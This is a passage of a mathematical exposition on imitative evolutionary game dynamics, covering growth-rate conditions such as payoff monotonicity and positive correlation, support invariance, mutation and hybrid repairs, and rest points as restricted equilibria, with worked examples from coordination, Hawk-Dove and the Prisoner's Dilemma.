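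Under repeated sampling, an agent who reconsiders its strategy draws random members of the population until it accepts one to copy. If it accepts a user of strategy $j$ with probability proportional to $w(F_j)$, then the member it copies uses $j$ with probability $x_j\,w(F_j) / \sum_k x_k\,w(F_k)$, which is the rate in the table.

If payoffs are positive and $w(F_j) = F_j$, the sum is the average payoff, and the equation becomes the Maynard Smith replicator dynamic:

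$$\dot x_i = x_i\,\frac{F_i(x) - \bar F(x)}{\bar F(x)}.$$

Weibull illustrates this dynamic with an agent who draws one unit at random from all the payoff that the population is currently earning and adopts the strategy that earned it. In a single population, dividing by the average payoff changes only the speed, so the population follows the same curves as under the replicator dynamic. Adding 1 to every payoff slows this dynamic but leaves the replicator dynamic unchanged. When several populations interact, each has its own average payoff and therefore its own speed factor, so the curves can change too.

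With $w(F_j) = \exp(F_j/\eta)$ and a noise level $\eta > 0$, repeated sampling gives the imitative logit dynamic, which Jonas Björnerstedt and Weibull introduced:

$$\dot x_i = \frac{x_i\,\exp(F_i(x)/\eta)}{\sum_k x_k\,\exp(F_k(x)/\eta)} - x_i.$$

The noise level controls how strongly payoffs affect the choice. In 1-2-3 coordination at $(0.3, 0.4, 0.3)$, where the average payoff is 0.68, the growth rates are:

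| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Replicator | −0.38 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Maynard Smith | −0.56 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Imitative logit, $\eta = 10$ | −0.038 | 0.012 | 0.022 |
| Imitative logit, $\eta = 0.1$ | −0.99 | −0.18 | 1.23 |

When $\eta$ is large, the exponential is almost linear over the range of payoffs, and the growth rates are close to the replicator's divided by $\eta$. When $\eta$ is small, most agents who reconsider choose the best strategy in use, so the population behaves much like one of optimisers. This fails near the boundary, where the best strategy may be rare. If one agent in a million uses a strategy that earns 1 more than the only alternative, then at $\eta = 0.1$ the payoff advantage multiplies its weight by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Even so, only about 2 per cent of the agents who reconsider adopt it, because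 there are so few users to copy.

### Conditions on growth rates

Weibull starts from the equation $\dot x_i = x_i\,G_i(x)$ rather than from the behavior of individual agents. A regular selection dynamic is any equation of this form in which the growth rates $G_i$ are Lipschitz continuous and their share-weighted mean $\sum_i x_i\,G_i(x)$ is zero, so that the shares keep summing to one. Regularity does not link growth rates to payoffs. That requires further conditions, which must hold at every state and for unused strategies too. The growth rate of an unused strategy is the rate at which a tiny group of its users would grow if one appeared.

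| Class | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Payoff monotonic | $G_i > G_j$ exactly when $F_i > F_j$ |
| Payoff positive | $G_i$ has the same sign as $F_i - \bar F$ |
| Weakly payoff positive | if any strategies earn more than the average, at least one of them has a positive growth rate |

The replicator dynamic meets all three conditions. With only two strategies, payoff monotonicity and payoff positivity coincide, because a strategy in use earns more than the average exactly when it earns more than the other one. With three strategies they can differ, as the last row of the growth-rate table shows. Under the imitative logit dynamic with $\eta = 0.1$, growth rates follow the same order as payoffs, but strategy 2 shrinks at rate 0.18 even though it earns 0.8 and the average is 0.68. Agents abandon it because strategy 3 earns slightly more and the rule magnifies the difference. This dynamic is therefore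 payoff monotonic but not payoff positive.

A dynamic can also be payoff positive without giving strategies with higher payoffs higher growth rates. If we alter the replicator dynamic smoothly in a small region around the same state, we can make strategy 2 grow at 0.21 and strategy 3 at 0.10 at that state, while strategy 1 still shrinks at 0.38. The weighted mean growth rate is still zero, since $0.3 \times (-0.38) + 0.4 \times 0.21 + 0.3 \times 0.10 = 0$. Both strategies with above-average payoffs grow, so the dynamic is payoff positive, but strategy 3 grows more slowly despite its higher payoff.

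Weak payoff positivity covers both classes. It follows directly from payoff positivity. To derive it from payoff monotonicity, suppose some strategy earns more than the average. If the strategies in use all earn the same, they have equal growth rates, which must be zero because their weighted mean is zero. The strategy that earns more is therefore unused, and monotonicity gives it a positive growth rate. If the strategies in use earn different amounts, the best of them earns more than the average and has the highest growth rate among them, which must be positive because the weighted mean is zero. The wider class of Zino and colleagues is also weakly payoff positive, since the strategy with the highest payoff gains from its exchanges with every strategy with a lower payoff and loses to none.

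Sandholm's imitative dynamics are the same equations as Weibull's payoff monotonic dynamics. The term-by-term comparison above shows one direction. For the other, given a payoff monotonic dynamic in a particular game, let $r_{ij}(x) = K + G_j(x)$, with $K$ large enough to keep all the rates positive. The net rate from $k$ to $j$ is $G_j - G_k$, which has the required order, and the growth rate of strategy $i$ under this protocol is $\sum_k x_k\,(G_i - G_k) = G_i$. Every payoff monotonic dynamic therefore comes from an imitative protocol. The protocol need not be plausible, because agents would have to react to $G_j(x)$, which can depend on the whole state in complicated ways.

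### Conditions on mixtures

Two narrower classes also compare the growth rates of mixtures. The growth rate of a mixture $p$ of pure strategies is the weighted mean $\sum_i p_i\,G_i(x)$, which is the rate at which the product of powers $x_1^{p_1} \cdots x_n^{p_n}$ grows. Samuelson and Zhang (1992), in *Evolutionary stability in asymmetric games*, called a dynamic aggregate monotonic if the growth rates of all mixtures are in the same order as their payoffs. This leaves almost no freedom. The payoffs and the growth rates of mixtures are both linear in $p$, and two linear functions that rank all mixtures alike can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. Since the weighted mean growth rate is zero, that constant must give

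$$G_i(x) = \lambda(x)\,[F_i(x) - \bar F(x)], \qquad \lambda(x) > 0.$$

In a single population, the aggregate monotonic dynamics are therefore the replicator dynamic with a speed that can vary from state to state. The Maynard Smith dynamic is one of them, with speed $\lambda = 1/\bar F$.

*Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies* (Hofbauer and Weibull, 1996) relaxed the condition to convex monotonicity. Under it, a mixture that earns more than a pure strategy must grow faster than that strategy, but a pure strategy that earns more than a mixture need not grow faster than the mixture. The paper introduced this class to find out when evolution eliminates strategies that always earn less than some mixture. *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (Viossat, 2011) added concave monotonicity, which instead requires a pure strategy that earns more than a mixture to grow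 faster than the mixture.

The names come from dynamics in which the growth rate of strategy $i$ is $f(F_i)$ minus the population mean of $f$, for some increasing function $f$. Viossat notes that such a dynamic is convex monotonic exactly when $f$ is convex, concave monotonic exactly when $f$ is concave, and aggregate monotonic exactly when $f$ is linear. This criterion applies to three of the four rules. Imitation of success is convex monotonic if $c$ is convex, repeated sampling if $w$ is convex, and dissatisfaction if $a$ is concave, since its $f$ is $-a$. The imitative logit dynamic is convex monotonic because the exponential is convex.

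At the state $(0.3, 0.4, 0.3)$, a mixture with weight 1/6 on strategy 1 and 5/6 on strategy 3 earns 0.8, the same as strategy 2. Under the replicator dynamic, the mixture and strategy 2 both grow at rate 0.12. Under the imitative logit dynamic with $\eta = 0.1$, the mixture grows at rate 0.86, while strategy 2 shrinks at rate 0.18. Because the logit rule is convex, strategy 3's small payoff lead produces enough growth to outweigh strategy 1's losses.

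Leaving ties aside, every aggregate monotonic dynamic is both convex and concave monotonic, and every convex or concave monotonic dynamic is payoff monotonic. Aggregate monotonic dynamics are also payoff positive, which follows from the formula with $\lambda$. Convex monotonicity guarantees only half of payoff positivity, because the share of every strategy with a below-average payoff must shrink, but the share of one with an above-average payoff may shrink too. The guaranteed half follows from taking the population state itself as the mixture, since its growth rate is zero.

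### Positive correlation

The conditions so far concern growth rates. Another compares the direction in which the whole state moves with the payoffs. Write $V(x)$ for the vector of absolute rates of change, $V_i(x) = x_i\,G_i(x)$. Sandholm calls the following condition positive correlation:

$$\text{if } V(x) \ne 0, \text{ then } V(x)\cdot F(x) > 0.$$

Under positive correlation, whenever the state moves, its direction makes an acute angle with the payoff vector. The entries of $V(x)$ sum to zero, so $V(x) \cdot F(x)$ divided by the number of strategies $n$ is the covariance between rates of change and payoffs, with every strategy weighted equally. The property is named for the positive sign of this covariance. Adding a constant to all payoffs changes the angle but not the product, so an acute angle stays acute.

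Sandholm (2013), in *Technical supplement to "Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics"*, proves that every imitative dynamic has this property. Suppose the state is moving. Since the shares sum to one, some strategies gain and others lose, and the total gain $m > 0$ equals the total loss. All these strategies are in use, because an unused strategy has $V_i = 0$. Each gaining strategy has a positive growth rate and each losing one a negative growth rate, so by payoff monotonicity every gaining strategy earns more than every losing one. Now replace the payoff of each gaining strategy by the lowest payoff among the gainers, and that of each losing strategy by the highest among the losers. Neither replacement can raise $V(x) \cdot F(x)$, so

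$$V(x)\cdot F(x) \;\ge\; m\,\Big(\min_{\text{gaining } i} F_i(x) - \max_{\text{losing } j} F_j(x)\Big) \;>\; 0.$$

At $(0.3, 0.4, 0.3)$ in 1-2-3 coordination, the replicator dynamic has $V = (-0.114, 0.048, 0.066)$. The inner product of $V$ and the payoff vector is 0.0636, and the angle between the two vectors is about 69 degrees. Under the imitative logit dynamic with $\eta = 0.1$, strategy 2 loses users instead of gaining them, but the inner product is still positive at 0.186, and the angle is about 72 degrees. For the replicator dynamic, the inner product always equals the variance of payoffs across the population, so it's zero only when all agents earn the same payoff.

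Other classes satisfy positive correlation for different reasons. Because the entries of $V$ sum to zero, subtracting the average payoff from every $F_i$ leaves the product unchanged, so it equals $\sum_i x_i\,G_i\,(F_i - \bar F)$. Under payoff positivity, no term of this sum can be negative. In the class of Zino and colleagues, each pair of strategies contributes $x_i x_k\,(r_{ki} - r_{ik})(F_i - F_k)$, which can't be negative either. Weak payoff positivity does not guarantee positive correlation. If strategy 2 gained users only from strategy 3 at the same state, a strategy with an above-average payoff would be growing, as the condition requires, but users would be moving from a payoff of 0.9 to one of 0.8. Positive correlation does not imply weak payoff positivity either, since users could move from a very bad strategy to a less bad but still below-average one while the shares of all above-average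 strategies stayed constant.

With two strategies, positive correlation determines the direction of motion whenever the population state changes. With three or more, it only rules out half of the possible directions, so it is a much weaker condition than payoff monotonicity. It is useful partly because this weakness lets it also apply to many dynamics in which agents don't imitate.

### One condition under several names

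Payoff monotonicity is Weibull's term. Nachbar (1990) called the same condition relative monotonicity, Samuelson and Zhang call it monotonicity, and Sandholm calls it monotone percentage growth rates. Bernergård and Mohlin (2019), in *Evolutionary selection against iteratively weakly dominated strategies*, keep Weibull's term and describe the dynamics as a class of imitative dynamics. Nachbar used "sign-preserving" for what Weibull calls payoff positive. Weibull's payoff linear dynamics are the aggregate monotonic dynamics whose speed factor $\lambda$ is Lipschitz continuous.

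Friedman (1991), in *Evolutionary Games in Economics*, applies his conditions at two levels. A dynamic is order compatible if the absolute rates of change $V_i$ of the strategies in use have the same order as their payoffs. Payoff monotonicity is the same condition on the growth rates $G_i$, which he calls a predynamic. The replicator dynamic is payoff monotone but not order compatible. At $(0.26, 0.44, 0.30)$ in 1-2-3 coordination, strategy 3 earns 0.90 and strategy 2 earns 0.88, but strategy 2's share rises faster, at 0.068 against 0.053, because it has more users. Friedman's weak compatibility is close to positive correlation, but it also requires that the state be at rest only when all the strategies in use earn the same payoff.

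## Support invariance: why absent strategies stay absent

An imitative dynamic has the form $\dot x_i = x_i\,G_i(x)$, so an unused strategy's share has a rate of change of zero. Sandholm proves that if the imitation rates are Lipschitz continuous, then along any path each share is either positive at every time or zero at every time, past and future. The support of the state therefore never changes. A zero rate at zero doesn't guarantee this by itself, since some solutions of $\dot x = \sqrt x$ leave zero even though the rate there is zero.

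### Two proofs

The first proof relies on the uniqueness of paths. Suppose that nobody uses strategy $i$ at time $s$, and consider the face of all states without strategy $i$. Everywhere on this face $\dot x_i = 0$, so the velocity points along the face. Any other share that is zero also has a zero rate of change, so the velocity never points out of the face, whether time runs forwards or backwards. The equation restricted to the face therefore has a path through $x(s)$ that stays in the face for all time. This path also solves the full equation, which has only one path through $x(s)$, so the population follows it and $x_i$ is always zero. It follows that a share that is positive at one time is never zero at another.

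The second proof gives a formula. Follow one path and treat the growth rate along it, $G_i(x(t))$, as a known function of time. The equation for $x_i$ is then linear, and its solution is

$$x_i(t) = x_i(0)\,\exp\Big(\int_0^t G_i(x(s))\,ds\Big).$$

The exponential is positive and finite at every finite time, so $x_i(t)$ has the same sign as $x_i(0)$. Growth rates are continuous on the simplex and therefore bounded. If $M$ is a bound on their size, then

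$$x_i(0)\,e^{-M|t|} \;\le\; x_i(t) \;\le\; x_i(0)\,e^{M|t|}.$$

A bounded growth rate limits how fast a rare strategy can spread. In Hawk-Dove, the replicator dynamic gives Hawks a growth rate of $(1-x)(1-2x)$, which never exceeds 1. Hawks that start as one agent in a million therefore need at least $\log 10^5 \approx 11.5$ units of time to reach 10 per cent, and the exact solution gives 11.9.

Neither proof uses the condition that strategies with higher payoffs grow faster. A population that copied its worst performers would keep its support too. Como, Fagnani and Zino (2020) prove the result forward in time for a population divided into communities in *Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks*, assuming only that imitation rates are Lipschitz continuous. A strategy can appear in a community that has never used it, because members also copy people they meet from other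 communities, but it cannot appear if nobody in the whole population uses it. Within a single community, the backward half of the theorem fails, because a share that is just rising from zero would have been negative a moment earlier.

### A smaller game on every face

With three strategies, the theorem divides the triangle into seven pieces: the interior, the three edges without their endpoints, and the three corners. Every path stays in the piece where it starts. With $n$ strategies there are $2^n - 1$ pieces, one for each possible support. Every face is a union of these pieces, as are its interior and its boundary, so all three are invariant.

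On a face, the absent strategies drop out of the sum $G_i(x) = \sum_k x_k\,(r_{ki} - r_{ik})$. Under the replicator dynamic and the four common kinds of copying rule, their payoffs don't matter either, because agents learn only the payoffs of strategies in use. The population then behaves exactly as it would in a smaller game without those strategies.

Every edge is therefore a two-strategy game. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, Rock takes over on the edge between Rock and Scissors, Paper on the edge between Paper and Rock, and Scissors on the edge between Scissors and Paper. The edges and corners form a loop, but no single path goes around it, because a population on an edge approaches the next corner without ever reaching it, and a population at a corner stays there.

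Strategies absent from the starting population cannot affect the outcome, so the result depends on which strategies the modeller includes. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) makes this point about the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If the only strategies are "always defect" and a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, either can take over under the replicator dynamic, depending on their initial shares.

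### Dying out in the limit

A share can shrink towards zero without ever reaching it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 5 and 0, the share $x$ of cooperators follows $\dot x = -x(1-x)(3-2x)$. Starting from one half, it falls to one in a thousand after 2.5 units of time and to one in a million after 4.8. After that, it shrinks by a factor of a million about every 4.6 units. The limit of the path, where everyone defects, has a smaller support than any state along it.

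A very rare strategy, unlike an absent one, can come back. By the exponential formula, its share depends on its whole history of growth rates. Take two strategies at an even split, and suppose outside conditions make strategy 1 earn 1 less than strategy 2 for 20 units of time and 1 more after that. Strategy 1's share first falls to about two in a billion. It then needs another 20 units to return to one half, even though it earns more throughout that time. The longer a strategy has done badly, the longer its share takes to recover once it starts to do well.

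When strategy 1 has a constant advantage of 1 over the rest of the population, the ratio $x/(1-x)$ grows as $e^t$. A starting share $x_0$ therefore needs $\log\big((1-x_0)/x_0\big)$ units of time to reach one half:

| Starting share | Time to reach one half |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 |
| 0 | never |

In the third case, the strategy stays below 1 per cent for the first 9.2 of the 13.8 time units, and an observer might easily think it absent during that period. An advantage of 2 would halve all these times except the last.

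### Where the theorem fails

Both proofs need some control over growth rates near zero. Suppose strategy 1 always earns 1 more than strategy 2, and users of strategy 2 notice strategy 1 at rate $\sqrt x$ instead of at a rate equal to its share $x$. Then $\dot x = (1-x)\sqrt x$, and the growth rate $(1-x)/\sqrt x$ becomes infinite as $x$ approaches zero. One path from zero stays there, but another, $x(t) = \tanh^2(t/2)$, reaches one half after only 1.76 units of time. Real copiers could not behave like this, because at $x = 0$ nobody is using strategy 1 for them to notice. The defect is in the equation, which treats a tiny share as far more visible than it is.

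Bounded growth rates are enough to rule this out. The equation $\dot x = x(1-x)\sqrt{|x - 1/2|}$ is not Lipschitz continuous at $x = 1/2$, and a population that starts there can stay or leave. But its growth rates are bounded, so by the second proof every path keeps its support.

Support invariance can also hold when agents favour rare strategies. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) studies agents who may meet several people before deciding whom to copy. Suppose an agent meets three people and picks at random among the different strategies they use. If the population has two strategies and one has a small share $x$, the agent picks that one with probability about $1.5x$. This bonus for rarity can make a strategy with a lower payoff grow faster than one with a higher payoff, but a strategy with zero share still cannot be picked because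 nobody the agent meets uses it.

Support invariance fails more thoroughly when agents can choose strategies that nobody uses. Mertikopoulos and Viossat call such dynamics innovative. Sandholm describes three standard examples:

- Under the best response dynamic, agents who reconsider switch to a current best reply, so $\dot x = b - x$ while $b$ is the only best reply.
- Under the Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamic, agents consider a strategy from the full list and adopt it at a rate equal to its advantage over the average payoff. This gives $\dot x_i = [F_i - \bar F]_+ - x_i \sum_j [F_j - \bar F]_+$.
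- Under the Smith dynamic, they also draw from the full list, but compare the candidate with their own strategy. This gives $\dot x_i = \sum_j x_j\,[F_i - F_j]_+ - x_i \sum_j [F_j - F_i]_+$.

The Smith rule differs from pairwise proportional imitation only in where the candidate comes from. In each of the three equations, the inflow into strategy $i$ lacks the factor $x_i$. If strategy 1 always earns 1 more than strategy 2 and nobody uses it at the start, the dynamics compare as follows:

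| Dynamic | $\dot x$ | $\dot x$ at $x = 0$ | Time from 0 to one half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replicator | $x(1-x)$ | 0 | never |
| Best response | $1-x$ | 1 | 0.69 |
| Brown-von Neumann-Nash | $(1-x)^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Smith | $1-x$ | 1 | 0.69 |

Half of the theorem still holds for these dynamics. In any mean dynamic, the outflow from strategy $i$ is its share times the rate at which its users switch. If that rate never exceeds $R$, then $x_i(t) \ge x_i(0)\,e^{-Rt}$ for $t \ge 0$, so a strategy in use stays in use. Under imitative dynamics, an unused strategy also stays unused, which is the other half of the theorem.

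A strategy in use can die out in finite time if switching rates have no bound. Sandholm describes the projection dynamic, under which agents feel less secure the rarer their strategy is and abandon it at a rate inversely proportional to its share. While every strategy is in use, each one's share changes at a rate equal to its payoff minus the unweighted mean of all payoffs. With two strategies and a constant payoff gap of 1, the worse strategy loses share at a constant rate of 1/2, so from an even split it disappears after one unit of time.

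### Finite populations

In a finite population of imitators, the support can shrink, because the last user of a strategy can switch to another one, but it cannot grow. A population that starts with $n$ strategies can lose at most $n-1$ of them, and each loss is permanent. The differential equation approximates a large population only over a fixed period, so it does not capture these losses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, with a population of 1,000, the equation gives less than one cooperator after 2.5 units of time, and the number then keeps falling without ever reaching zero.

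If every strategy can lose users by chance, the population ends up with a single strategy. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) models one population of people who choose whether to commit a crime and another of inspectors who choose whether to inspect. Agents copy only peers who earned more. The corresponding replicator equations predict stable oscillations, but in the finite model chance eventually removes strategies, and the mixed equilibrium is never the long-run outcome.

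Many finite-population models therefore add rare mutations. In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), imitation usually returns the population to a single strategy before the next mutant appears, so there are seldom more than two strategies at once. The long-run behaviour is then a random walk between one-strategy states, with transition probabilities that depend on the chance that a single mutant takes over the population.

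That chance can be small even for a better strategy. Suppose that two agents meet and the first copies the second with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\beta d})$, where $d$ is the second agent's payoff advantage and $\beta$ measures how strongly payoffs affect copying. If the new strategy always earns $d$ more than the old one, a single user among $N$ agents takes over with probability

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\beta d}}{1 - e^{-N\beta d}}.$$

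With $N = 100$ and $\beta d = 0.1$, the probability that a single mutant's strategy takes over the population is 9.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a strategy that earns the same as the old one. A better strategy that returns through one mutant will therefore usually disappear again, whereas in the differential equation any positive share of it is certain to spread.

### A fact about copying, or missing mutation?

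Under the replicator dynamic, a population with only one strategy never changes. Weibull calls this in a sense an "artifact" of the dynamic. Offspring always inherit their parent's strategy in the model, so evolution cannot start. Weibull still leaves mutation out of the equation and treats it as an occasional shock, in which a small share of agents suddenly switch strategies. He then asks whether the unchanged equation returns the population to its earlier state. This approach works if mutations are rare enough for the population to settle between them.

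Sandholm instead blames agents who only imitate. In Sandholm (2005), *Excess Payoff Dynamics and Other Well-Behaved Evolutionary Dynamics*, the judgement depends on the application, because people in some economic settings may plausibly go on ignoring a good strategy that nobody uses, while in others they would eventually find it. Mertikopoulos and Viossat also speak of an artifact, but they mean that growth rates under standard imitative dynamics follow the order of payoffs. They attribute this to the dynamics' biological origin, and their own alternatives still keep absent strategies absent.

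Agents can't copy a strategy that nobody uses, so copying alone can't introduce an absent strategy. The disagreement is about whether a given population has any other source of strategies. Most do, and for them a share that stays at exactly zero is an idealisation. But an absent strategy still starts slowly. Suppose that agents switch to a random other strategy at a rate of one in a million per unit of time. A previously absent strategy with an advantage of 1 then reaches one half after about 13.8 units, the same as if one agent in a million had used it from the start. Mutation therefore replaces permanent absence with a finite delay, which grows only logarithmically as mutation becomes rarer.

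### Mutation terms and committed agents

The simplest repair is to write mutation into the equation. *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (2025) combines two ways of doing so. Multiplicative mutation happens at birth. If $q_{ji}$ is the probability that the offspring of a $j$-user uses $i$, and payoffs are birth rates, then

$$\dot x_i = \sum_j x_j\,F_j(x)\,q_{ji} - x_i\,\bar F(x).$$

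This is the replicator dynamic when offspring always inherit their parent's strategy. Additive mutation can happen at any time. If agents switch to each of the other $n - 1$ strategies at rate $\mu$, regardless of payoff, the equation gains the term $\mu\,(1 - n x_i)$. This term equals $\mu$ when $x_i = 0$, so an absent strategy enters the population at rate $\mu$.

Both forms bring in unused strategies regardless of their payoffs. With additive mutation at $\mu = 0.01$, the Prisoner's Dilemma population settles at about 0.33 per cent cooperators instead of none, although defection always earns more. Sandholm objects to such perturbations because the behaviour they assume looks ad hoc, the remaining rest points only approximate Nash equilibria, and near those points and near the boundary the population moves towards strategies with lower payoffs. At the all-defect state, for example, mutation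 moves agents from a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 0.

Another fix is to assume a few committed agents who never change their strategy. If one agent in a thousand always uses strategy 1, its share cannot fall below that level, however long it does badly. In the example where strategy 1 does badly for 20 units of time, its share would then recover to one half within 6.9 units instead of 20. The drawback, as with mutation, is that committed users of a bad strategy keep it in the population.

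An absent strategy can also return because some agents choose it as a best reply. *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* (2026) models a two-strategy population in which some agents imitate successful others and the rest choose a best reply, with payoffs that differ between agents. Once the best responders bring back a lost strategy, the imitators can spread it. Differences in payoffs also make copying less reliable. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) points out that an agent may copy a strategy that gives its current user a high payoff but would lower the copier's own payoff.

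### Adding a little direct comparison

Sandholm's repair lets each agent imitate most of the time and occasionally compare strategies directly. Let $V$ be an imitative dynamic, and let $W$ be a dynamic with positive correlation whose rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria, such as the Smith dynamic. Sandholm proves that for any positive weights $a$ and $b$, however small $b$ is, the hybrid

$$\dot x = a\,V(x) + b\,W(x)$$

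has positive correlation too, and its rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria.

The proof uses the fact that at a Nash equilibrium, no feasible movement has a positive inner product with the payoff vector, because no strategy earns more than those in use. Positive correlation therefore implies that $V$ and $W$ are both zero, so the hybrid is at rest. At any other state, $W$ is not zero, so $W(x)\cdot F(x) > 0$, while $V(x)\cdot F(x) \ge 0$ whether or not imitation moves the population. The hybrid's inner product with payoffs is then positive, so the population moves. In Hawk-Dove, a population of Doves is at rest under imitation alone, but under the hybrid some Doves switch to Hawk because Hawk would earn 2 instead of 1.

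The Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamic can also serve as $W$, and Sandholm adds that a suitable version leaves local stability unchanged. If agents adopt each strategy at a rate proportional to a power greater than 1 of its payoff advantage over the average, the added term has zero derivative at every Nash equilibrium. So if linearization determines whether an equilibrium is stable under imitation, it gives the same answer for the hybrid.

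Unlike mutation, direct comparison does not shift the equilibria, but it does not remove the delay. With weight $1 - \varepsilon$ on the replicator dynamic and $\varepsilon$ on the Smith dynamic, an absent strategy with a payoff advantage of 1 reaches half the population after $\log\big((1+\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$ units of time, or 4.6 units when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and 13.8 when it is one in a million. Agents also need a way to find out what a strategy would earn when no one is using it.

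Mertikopoulos and Viossat explain that when an unused best reply enters the population, its growth rate is infinite because its share is rising from zero at a positive rate. If the dynamic responds smoothly to payoffs, rare strategies that are almost best replies also grow very fast, sometimes faster than slightly better strategies with more users. The mechanism that brings in good unused strategies can therefore, in some games, keep strictly dominated ones from dying out.

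## Rest points and restricted equilibria

A population of imitators can stop moving at a state where some absent strategy would earn more than the ones in use. Sandholm calls a state $x$ a restricted equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium of the smaller game that contains only the strategies in its support:

$$\text{if } x_i > 0, \text{ then } F_i(x) \ge F_j(x) \text{ for every strategy } j \text{ with } x_j > 0.$$

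This definition differs from that of Nash equilibrium only in the final condition, $x_j > 0$. Since any two strategies in use must each earn at least as much as the other, a state is a restricted equilibrium exactly when all strategies in use earn the same payoff.

### The theorem

The rest points of every imitative dynamic are exactly the restricted equilibria. The proof uses only the form $\dot x_i = x_i\,G_i(x)$, payoff monotonicity, and the fact that the share-weighted mean of the growth rates is zero.

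If $x$ is a rest point, then $x_i\,G_i(x) = 0$ for every $i$, so every strategy in use has a growth rate of zero. Under payoff monotonicity, strategies with equal growth rates have equal payoffs, so all strategies in use earn the same payoff.

Now suppose all the strategies in use have the same payoff. Their growth rates are then equal, and since their weighted mean is zero, each growth rate is zero and the state is a rest point.

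The proof uses the order of the growth rates, not their size. As Weibull points out, all payoff monotonic dynamics in a given game therefore have the same rest points. This holds for the replicator dynamic, the Maynard Smith dynamic and the imitative logit dynamic at any noise level, even though they may move at different speeds and in different directions. We can find these rest points from the payoffs without knowing how agents copy each other.

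Some dynamics that are not payoff monotonic have the same rest points. Under payoff positivity, a strategy's growth rate is zero exactly when it earns the average payoff, so the population is at rest exactly when all strategies in use earn the same. In the wider class of Zino and colleagues, strategies with equal payoffs lose users to each other at equal rates, so the flows cancel at a restricted equilibrium. If the strategies in use earn different amounts, the best of them gains users overall and the state changes. Weak payoff positivity does not guarantee these rest points. In a game where all strategies always earn the same, it imposes no condition, so the population can move even though every state is a Nash equilibrium.

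### Copying that ignores the size of payoffs

The theorem can fail for agents who only ever copy each other. Loginov (2019), in *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics*, studies agents who look at one other agent and copy whenever that agent's latest payoff was higher than their own. This is the "imitate if better" rule that failed Schlag's test, now applied to a game. One of Loginov's examples is:

| | 1 | 2 |
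| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |

Let $x$ be the share of strategy 1. It earns $10x$ on average and strategy 2 always earns 3, so the mixed Nash equilibrium is at $x = 0.3$. A user of strategy 2 who observes a user of strategy 1 will copy if that agent has just earned 10, which has probability $x$. A user of strategy 1 who observes a user of strategy 2 will copy after earning 0, which has probability $1 - x$. Hence

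$$\dot x = x(1-x)\,[x - (1-x)] = x(1-x)(2x-1).$$

The mixed rest point is at one half, where strategy 1 earns 5 and strategy 2 earns 3. At the Nash equilibrium, strategy 1's share falls at a rate of 0.084, although both strategies earn the same on average. Replacing the 10 with 100 moves the Nash equilibrium to 0.03 but does not move the rest point, because agents respond only to which payoff is higher.

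The rest points therefore depend on how copying responds to average payoffs, not just on the fact that agents copy. However, Loginov proves that when the matrix contains only two distinct payoffs, the rule gives the replicator dynamic, up to a constant change of speed.

### Nash equilibria, interior states and pure states

At a Nash equilibrium, all the strategies in use earn the same, so every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of every imitative dynamic. At an interior state there are no absent strategies, so the definitions of Nash equilibrium and restricted equilibrium coincide. Every interior rest point is therefore a Nash equilibrium:

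$$\text{interior rest points} \;\subseteq\; \text{Nash equilibria} \;\subseteq\; \text{rest points}.$$

A rest point on the boundary is a Nash equilibrium only if no absent strategy would earn more than the common payoff of the strategies in use. Otherwise it is unstable, but Sandholm notes that the population moves away from it slowly, since continuous dynamics are slow near rest points.

A pure state, in which everyone uses the same strategy, is a rest point whatever the payoffs. At a rest point, all strategies present must earn the same payoff, and this holds automatically when only one is present. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 5 and 0, a population of cooperators is at rest even though a defector would earn 5 instead of 4.

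A pure state is at rest whatever the payoffs, so its being at rest tells us nothing about the game, which is why Weibull's word "artifact" fits. If a mixed state is at rest, the strategies in use earn equal payoffs, but this implies nothing about the payoffs of absent strategies. Mixed rest points that are not Nash equilibria therefore have a milder form of the same defect.

### Interior rest points form a convex set

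With linear payoffs $F(x) = Ax$, any mixture of two interior rest points is also a rest point. Let $x$ and $y$ be interior rest points, with every strategy earning $c$ at $x$ and $d$ at $y$. For a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, let $z = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)y$. Then for every strategy $i$

$$(Az)_i = \alpha\,(Ax)_i + (1-\alpha)\,(Ay)_i = \alpha c + (1-\alpha)d.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $i$, so all strategies earn the same payoff at $z$. All shares are positive at $z$ because they are positive at $x$ and $y$, so $z$ is an interior rest point too.

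The calculation also works when $\alpha$ is negative or greater than 1, as long as $z$ stays in the simplex. If there are two interior rest points, every point of the simplex on the line through them is therefore a rest point, including the two endpoints on the boundary. All these points are Nash equilibria, since every strategy earns the same payoff there. A game with three strategies can have no interior rest point, exactly one, a line of them across the triangle, or an interior made up entirely of rest points.

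Splitting Dove in the Hawk-Dove game into two strategies that differ only in name produces such a line. The population is at rest whenever half the agents are Hawks, regardless of how the other half is divided between the two kinds of Dove. These states form a line from $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$ to $(1/2, 0, 1/2)$.

Convexity can fail if payoffs aren't linear. Suppose that strategy 2 always earns zero and strategy 1 earns $(x_1 - 1/4)(3/4 - x_1)$, which is positive only when $x_1$ is between 1/4 and 3/4. The states with $x_1 = 1/4$ and $x_1 = 3/4$ are rest points, but at $x_1 = 1/2$ strategy 1 earns 1/16 and its share grows.

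### At most one on each face

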